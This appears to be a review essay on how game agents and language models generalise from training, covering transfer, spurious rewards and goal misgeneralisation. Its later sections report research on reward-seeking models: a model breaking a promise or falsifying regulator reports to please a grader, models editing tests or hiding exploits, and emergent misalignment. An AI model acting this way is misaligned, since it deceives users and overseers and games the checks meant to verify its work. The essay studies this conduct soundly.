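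Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. It compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved performance in the worlds the models trained on. Training on more varied worlds improved transfer to related worlds, but helped only a little in very different ones. Early in training, the models learned how to use the controls, which was useful almost everywhere. Later, they learned mostly about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

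The choice of objective still matters. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same recordings of 41 Atari games with several different objectives, then fine-tuned them on the five new games. Predicting the next item worked best in all five, and estimating the value of each action did worse. Larger networks improved the results of next-item prediction but did not reliably improve those of value estimation, which is less stable to train. All the methods beat learning from scratch, so training on many games helped with every objective.

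Prediction also has the practical advantage that a language model can learn with a single loss from the vast amount of text people have already written. Reinforcement learning needs a world to act in and a way to score each task. Luo and colleagues point out that both take a lot of resources to provide for a wide range of games. That helps explain why the broadest systems began with next-token prediction, even though AdA shows that training on reward can also produce general skills.

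### Imitation and frozen weights

Richard Sutton and other critics of language models object that these models learn by imitating people. A model's loss is lowest when it reproduces human text as it is, including the mistakes. For example, a perfect predictor trained on chess games of mixed quality would follow a beginner's opening with a beginner's blunder. Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that a network trained on such games estimates how skilled the players are. These critics argue that human ability limits how capable the model can become, and that the supply of human text will eventually run out.

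A model that has learned from players of all levels can be steered to play like the best of them, so the first part of this objection is too strong. Lee and colleagues did this by shifting their network's predictions towards high future reward. In several games, its three best attempts had a higher average score than the best game in its training data. Other programs played the training games, but the principle also applies to human data. A model can also have a combination of skills that no one person has.

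Models can also produce new training data. To improve SIMA 2 at ASKA, the SIMA Team gave it a fixed set of tasks chosen by people and had Gemini watch videos of its attempts and score them from 0 to 100. After several rounds of training on this experience, SIMA 2 passed 50, the mark for success, on every task in the set, and it scored higher than people had on some. In the full version of the method, Gemini also suggests the tasks. Luo and colleagues describe another project, in which an AI system turned web games into 568 training environments. Practice in these environments raised a model's progress on a separate set of games from 30% to 53%. Both projects still involve human data, since the models learned from it, but the supply of human demonstrations is no longer a strict limit. Companies also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't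 require imitating anyone's solution.

A second objection is that a language model stops learning once its training ends. It can pick up a new rule during a conversation but loses it when the conversation is deleted, whereas a person can build on what they learned the day before. The SIMA Team similarly criticizes training agents on fixed recordings, which it says focuses on "a trained *model* rather than a learning *process*".

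One approach is to store what the model learns outside its weights. Luo and colleagues report that in 2026 four agents running on Gemini 4 defeated the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in Minecraft, after about 27 hours in a randomly generated world, writing 2,783 small programs along the way. Saved programs and notes let an agent reuse what it has worked out, even though its network hasn't changed. But they can also mislead the agent, because a summary may leave out an important exception or be out of date after the rules change. And they work only if the model can express what it has learned in words or code, which is easier for a recipe than for the timing of a jump.

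The other answer is to keep changing the weights, as Sutton plans to do with Oak. That brings back forgetting and loss of plasticity, and SIMA 2's lower science score suggests that large models can forget too. For now, developers usually combine fixed weights with longer prompts and stored notes, and retrain the model from time to time. This is a limitation, but a fixed objective does not cause it, since AdA also had a fixed objective and learned each new task as it went along.

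### Is a new design still needed for each task?

As of 2026, tasks that consist of reading and writing text or code do not each need a separately trained system. The same models that answer questions can also play and build games. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a shooting game from a single prompt, working for about eight hours without human feedback. Nobody had to design a network or define an objective for that game, whereas DeepMind had to train a new AlphaZero network for every game.

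A new kind of action can still require extra training. Without its game training, the small Gemini model behind SIMA 2 completed only 3.2% of tasks in ten virtual worlds, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%. Both had been trained on a lot of text about games but had not learned to control one with a keyboard and mouse. The agents that defeated the Ender Dragon didn't need this skill because they sent commands through a software library. This approach requires a library for each game, so some game-specific work remains even if the model is general.

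A general model may choose a good action but respond too late, which can be a reason for a different design. Luo and colleagues describe a test that compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with a faster model made for quick decisions on six types of game. When the games paused to wait for GPT-6.1 Sol, it did better than the faster model in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.5.

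Developers therefore still build specialised systems. In November 2026, Google DeepMind listed separate models for video, music, virtual worlds and robots alongside Gemini, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of the robot model. But specialising often means adapting a general model or adding a part to it, as with SIMA 2, instead of training a new one from random weights. In the shooting game PUBG, for example, a computer-controlled teammate uses a language model to choose a plan and a faster control system to move, aim and take cover.

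## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improve anything else?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. Only a few fields have such checks, so it matters whether this training also improves the model's work in other fields.

### Two ways to score an answer

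In training with a verifiable reward, the model receives a problem x and writes an answer y, usually with its working. A checker compares the final result with the known one:

r(x, y) = 1 if the final result in y matches the known answer to x, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward. An answer with a correct result earns the full reward even if its working is faulty.

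GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward R with the others:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from it.

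Most requests have no known answer to check against. For these, developers train a second network, the reward model, on a large collection of human preferences, and use its scores as the reward. It reads the request and the whole answer and never sees a correct solution. The quantity to maximise is usually

average score from the reward model − β × distance from the model's original behaviour

where β sets how strongly training discourages the model from drifting away from how it wrote before. Like winning at chess, both objectives are fixed.

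### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Training with a checker and training with a reward model usually differ in prompts as well as rewards, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure, with β set to 0. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

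The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, GPQA contains hard science questions, and HumanEval contains programming tasks. AlpacaEval measures conversation by how often a language model judges the reply better than GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
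| Maths, checker | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Training on chat requests scored by a reward model raised the mathematics score nearly as much as the mathematics training did. About 4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics, and 24% concerned technology and computing. The mathematics training had a clear advantage over chat on only one mathematics test, the harder AIME competition, where it raised the score from 7.7 to 14.3 and chat training raised it to 11.7.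 It also did better on MBPP, a second programming test, scoring 61.1 against 56.4 for chat.

Conversation improved much less with a checker, whichever prompts it used. Even an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checked questions scored only 30.3. The reward model's advantage was small on mathematics, where answers differ mainly in correctness, and grew as the prompts became more open-ended. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the results in the same order, with 8.9 for checked mathematics and 21.9 for chat.

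The order of training also mattered. Training on checked mathematics and then chat gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, and a conversation score of 48.8. Training on mathematics second lowered the conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2.

Some of these gains probably come from learning to answer properly. On another conversation test, the share of the model's replies that ran to the length limit fell from a quarter to 3% after training on checked mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, gained only 2.5 points in conversation and 1.8 in programming from the same mathematics training. Training on chat requests with the reward model still raised its conversation score from 20.8 to 35.1. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9 in programming, far below the smaller Qwen3 model, and rose to 87.2, so its starting score almost certainly understated its ability.

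The improvement on MATH500 is more convincing. Yin and colleagues sorted the 4B model's errors and found that training on checked mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%. Before that training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting. But all the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and each task took a single reply, so the results don't cover long tasks in which a model has to act and respond to what happens. Two runs with identical settings also differed by 4 points on GPQA, so small differences on that test are hard to interpret.

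### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. The type of training predicted improvement in other fields better than model size or design did. To test the effect of training type directly, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model, and the other by reinforcement learning with a checker.

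| Test | Before | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation did about equally well in mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so training tends to change its other writing less. Huan and colleagues measured much smaller changes in word probabilities and internal activity in the model trained this way. Part of the apparent transfer is therefore less forgetting, as in instruction following, where the score barely moved. The gain in programming is harder to explain as less forgetting.

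*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, a model's accuracy had risen by 1.7 points on tasks like those in training and fallen by 0.3 points on others. The gap continued to widen until the model had seen all the training data once.

Studies can also disagree because they extract a model's answers differently. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a model correctly answered a question about running speed in an ordinary sentence. After reinforcement learning, it gave the same answer inside a box, the format common in mathematics training. A scoring program that checked only the box marked the first answer wrong. On 500 science questions, the measured gain after reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that accepted both formats.

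Lyu repeated this comparison on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of 7-billion-weight models. Each pair was one model before and after training on checkable problems. The average gain was 22.5 points when the answers were scored with programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 when Lyu scored the same answers with his own program, so 82% of the original gain came from a change in answer format. A separate check, in which language models read the full answers, put that share at 77%. For a 32-billion-weight pair trained with another method, however, only about 2% of the gain came from format. The problem is serious for some small models, but it doesn't discredit every report of transfer. Lyu did not test programming or conversation.

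### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents that act over many steps transfer less well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each language model in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), item crafting in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The table gives scores for a model with 7 billion weights.

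| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Across this model and a smaller one, training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training and by an average of about 3 points in the others. It sometimes lowered scores elsewhere. For example, training in the grid world cut the shopping score by almost two thirds. Skills transferred much better from easier to harder tasks within the same environment. Training on only the easier shopping tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

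*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026), a study from Meta, found that scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Transfer depended less than expected on how realistic the training environment was or how closely its text resembled the test environment's. Practice in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, improved performance on simulated laboratory work more than practice on household chores did, although the chores look more like laboratory tasks. The environments that transferred best required long plans and gave the agent a lot of information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions improved transfer without changing the task, much as random opening moves had helped the Amidar agents.

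Training on several tasks is another remedy. *AgentRL* (2025) reports that agents trained on one of five tasks did poorly on the others, while a single agent trained on all five nearly matched each specialist at its own task. Xi and colleagues also found that training in several environments, together or one after another, improved overall results and caused little forgetting.

A system trained to predict how an environment responds, rather than to act in it, transferred more widely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also improved at predicting the results of software engineering work (52.0 to 63.5), searches (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5), without training in those areas. The gains appeared within the first ten training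 steps, which suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge.

### From simple games to mathematics

Training on games has been reported to improve mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and was rewarded, as in chess, for whether it won, drew or lost. The training included no mathematics problems, but Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating expert play in all three games raised it only to 39.7. *SPIRAL* also reports that a separate project, ViGaL, had improved a model's mathematics by training it on visual games.

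The proposed explanation is that games teach general habits of reasoning. For example, a poker player who holds the worst card and faces a bet can work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two. Late in training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of the games examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The model used both habits in both settings, but this doesn't show that it learned them from the games, since it may reason this way whenever it writes out its working.

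Other results in the same study suggest that the games mostly brought out what the model could already do. The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already received further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games of Pig, a dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%, the same as an instruction-tuned model that had not trained on these games. Tic-tac-toe involves no dice, so the base model had probably learned mainly how to take part in a game properly.

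### Rewards from a coin toss

If training on a game can bring out mathematical ability, does the reward have to mean anything? In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
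| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of this effect to how Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing computer code that it can't run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards increased the share to about 90%. If accuracy had stayed the same for each type of answer, that shift would have added only about 8 percentage points, so something else must have changed too.

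Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction because of a rule in GRPO called clipping. In a typical setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only limit decreases. Over many random updates, likely tokens tend to become even more likely. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that clipping strengthens behavior learned in pretraining in this way.

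*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes two rival explanations for gains from random rewards. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards whatever their family, and that clipping is too weak to explain the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) also reports that random rewards can help even when the model had not seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the chat format used at the start of training lowered the Qwen model's score, so part of the later gain may be recovery from that drop.

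In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found an exception by training an intermediate version of OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens, with random rewards. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This training contained no real problems and no information about what was correct, so the ability must have come from the model's earlier training.

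These results weaken the case that SPIRAL's games taught mathematics, but they don't refute it. In the SPIRAL team's experiments, self-play kept improving the model, while training against a fixed opponent helped at first and then levelled off. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random, which made the rewards partly random. So meaningless rewards were not enough in that experiment, although playing a random opponent also rewards careless play, which is not quite the same as assigning rewards at random. In an essay on several such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a simpler standard, that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the model could do beforehand with a good prompt.

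### New skill or existing ability?

Training on checkable tasks may teach a model general skills it didn't have, or it may make the model more reliable at using what it learned from text. Researchers often try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. Training might raise the 5% to 60% without enabling the model to solve any problem that it couldn't already solve occasionally.

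*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, in several model families, trained models did better than the original models when allowed one attempt but worse when allowed many. The original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Yin and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. On three years of AIME together, training on checked mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 33.3% to 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, the original model solved 11 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 9, a difference too small to be conclusive.

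The abilities a model already has explain why random rewards can work, why their effect depends so much on the model, why training on chat requests improves mathematics, and why so little training is enough. In Yin and colleagues' study, training on 1,000 chat requests raised the HumanEval score to 83.5, and using 5,000 did not raise it further. The conversation score kept rising, from 34.8 to 61.2, so conversation seems to require more actual learning, though the larger set also meant more training steps.

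The idea that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has explains some findings less well. Correct rewards clearly beat random ones on the 2025 AIME, whose problems Shao and colleagues' models could not have seen in pretraining. In Xi and colleagues' study, a model with 3 billion weights went from 13% to 92% in the household environment, and practice on easy tasks enabled larger models to do hard ones. These gains probably involved learning how the environment works, even if the model already knew what a fridge is. But reinforcement learning needed some ability to build on. Llama-3.1-8B almost never succeeded in the simulated laboratory, and Liu and colleagues at Meta could not get it to make progress there until they first trained it on expert demonstrations.

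The difference between new and existing ability is also a matter of degree. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, which has a tiny chance of producing every move of a brilliant game, but it would be odd to say that training merely brought out an ability it already had. Similarly, if a language model would need a billion attempts to find a proof, training that lets it find the proof in one attempt has, in practice, given it a new ability.

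So far, the improvements that spread widely, such as those from mathematics to programming or from poker to mathematics, seem to come mostly from abilities the model already had. The improvements that look most like new skill tend to stay in the environment where the model practised. A narrow reward can therefore improve a model's work in many fields if pretraining already covered them. Game-playing networks trained from random weights had no pretraining, so they could not improve this way. Nearly all of the experiments on pretrained models, though, used short training runs and models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Shao and colleagues conclude that such training mostly brings out existing abilities, but they limit this conclusion to the amounts of computing used in open research.

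## Does training on many scores teach a model to pursue the score itself?

An agent can carry a skill into a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. This happened with agents trained on the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right during training.

### The agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation earns little reward because it competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The Amidar agents, by contrast, had lost the skill as well.

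An agent that ignores the coin still often bumps into it. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

More variety in training helped when it included the coin's position. The training levels already differed in layout, but the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too.

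Maze experiments gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", so it is debatable whether this was a mistake. In another maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its reward.

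Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn a robust skill, and some other goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. An agent is especially likely to learn the other goal if that goal is simpler, like "go right", or can be achieved more often, like collecting keys. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 new environments, and also found that conspicuous features drive what agents pursue.

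### From the coin to the grader

In language models trained by reinforcement learning, reward in every task correlates with the judgement of the grader, the program or network that scores the answers. A reward-seeking model chooses its actions by predicting what the grader will reward. Not every system trained on reward does this, since an agent could memorise a good action for every situation without representing a grader.

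*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. A user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model gave an even number.

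Training on varied tasks may encourage a model to pursue the score itself, because working out what the grader rewards can help with every task, while a trick for one task helps only with that task. The essay *Physics of RL* turns this argument into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that rely on task-specific methods, and tracks how training changes the share of each. The shares depend on three quantities. The skill gap is how much better the model scores when it reasons about the grader. Learnability is how fast each approach improves with practice. Transfer is how much practice in one environment carries over to the others.

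A simplified calculation shows how these interact. Suppose attempts that involve reasoning about the grader succeed 60% of the time and other attempts 40%, and that each round of training changes the odds of reasoning about the grader as follows:

new odds = old odds × 0.6 / 0.4

Suppose also that after ten rounds the task-specific methods catch up and the odds stop changing. With a single task, a model that initially reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000 ends up doing so in about 5.5% of attempts. Now suppose there are ten tasks, and each round on one counts as a tenth of a round on every other, but only for reasoning about the grader. Ten rounds on each task then have the effect of 19.

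| Number of tasks | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 11% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

The full model lets both skills improve with use, so reward-seeking can take over even without an early advantage if it improves fast enough. The model also predicts that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments training needs before reward-seeking takes over. *Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another. Reward-seeking still grows with the variety of environments, as long as it helps on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills.

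Those are big assumptions. The toy model also assumes that every attempt falls cleanly into one of the two groups, that either approach could eventually reach a perfect score, that getting better at one doesn't improve the other, and that transfer from different environments simply adds up. The essay says several of these are unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models.

Readers of the essay raised a more basic objection. Arithmetic, planning ahead and checking one's work also help in many environments, and nobody would call them reward-seeking. So the argument predicts that varied training favours general strategies, but not which ones, and developers would welcome most of them. Another reader pointed out that the argument ignores the effort of reasoning about the grader. If the model must still learn each task to do well, that effort may be better directed at the task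 itself. But if one general strategy can replace many separate skills, taking effort into account would favour that strategy.

A model's starting point also matters, as the table shows. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it ends up learning. Two models could therefore develop different habits from the same reinforcement learning because their earlier training on text differed.

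*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave this kind of reasoning stronger support. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The objection about arithmetic applies here too, since many good habits also work across environments. Researchers would have to measure a real training run to know whether reward-seeking is one of the strategies that spread.

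### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Measuring reward-seeking is hard because a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning helps only sometimes, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, some models recognised that they were being tested and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

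They therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated it as an established fact. In one set, OpenAI's automatic graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so there is no behaviour in them to copy. One copy of the model trains on each set, and both copies then do the same programming tasks. The measure is

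gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. In early experiments without this conflict, the method failed to identify whom a model was trying to please.

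To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that a small gap isn't reliable evidence of whom a model was trained to please.

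They then applied the method to four checkpoints saved during a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. The style choices tested were the use of comprehensions, the choice of quotation marks and the handling of errors. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three. The gaps changed much less when the documents set those three against each other, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to anything it read about people's preferences. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

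List comprehensions are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
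|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, including when that meant being honest against the leadership's wishes. It had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so only the belief that honesty is rewarded changed its behaviour much. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, the model recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader only tests the code, then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could get ahead by falsifying reports for a regulator.

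Redwood Research supplied two more models for the study. It had trained them on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. The average gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's staff already had the impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

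### How far the result extends

OpenAI never released these o3 checkpoints, which hadn't had the usual pre-release safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning did in one run, not how the o3 that people used would behave. Safety training might remove the tendency. Højmark and colleagues worry that it might instead teach a reward-seeker what graders want in safety tests, which would improve its scores without changing why it behaves well. In CoinRun, moving the coin fixed the problem because it separated the coin from the wall. Developers can't similarly train a model on cases where the grader's judgement and the reward differ, because the grader decides the reward.

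Some evidence comes from later models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Neither finding measures reward-seeking directly, because cheating can come from a narrow habit and a model can detect a grader without pursuing a high score.

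The first attempt to repeat the result on another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that with a new model it would be hard to tell a real absence of reward-seeking from documents that hadn't worked. They had revised their own documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. Still, Olmo is a counterexample to any claim that such training always produces reward-seekers. This is consistent with the toy model, since a model that rarely reasons about graders at first may need far more variety before it does so habitually.

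Reward may also not be exactly what these models pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some closely related motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and carry different risks. For example, a model might want to get through training unchanged, and pursue reward only because that helps. Højmark and colleagues' test would count such a model as a reward-seeker, because it measures how much the model's actions depend on the grader, not why they do. This model and one that wanted reward itself would act the same in the test, but might act differently once no grader could affect them.

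### Narrow training, broad changes in conduct

Most of the skills that agents learned in one text environment did not transfer to others, but conduct seems to spread more easily. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. This largely disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the effect came from training the model to deceive someone, not from the code alone.

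Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks led to misaligned behaviour in other situations. One remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it no longer goes against instructions. This helps but doesn't always remove the misaligned behaviour, which may return in particular contexts.

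One way to describe these results is in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends this approach for studying language models. If writing insecure code draws on a pattern that also produces other kinds of deception, then rewarding the code strengthens those other kinds too. Pretraining on human text would supply such patterns, much as it supplied the mathematical ability that training on simple games seemed to bring out. A chess network has no pattern for deceiving a user, so training it on a bad chess objective could not produce this effect.

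Good conduct can spread in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved well beyond the situations it had practised. On over 80% of more than 50 tests, it did better than a comparison model that had received the same amount of training.

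## Could a single reward produce general intelligence?

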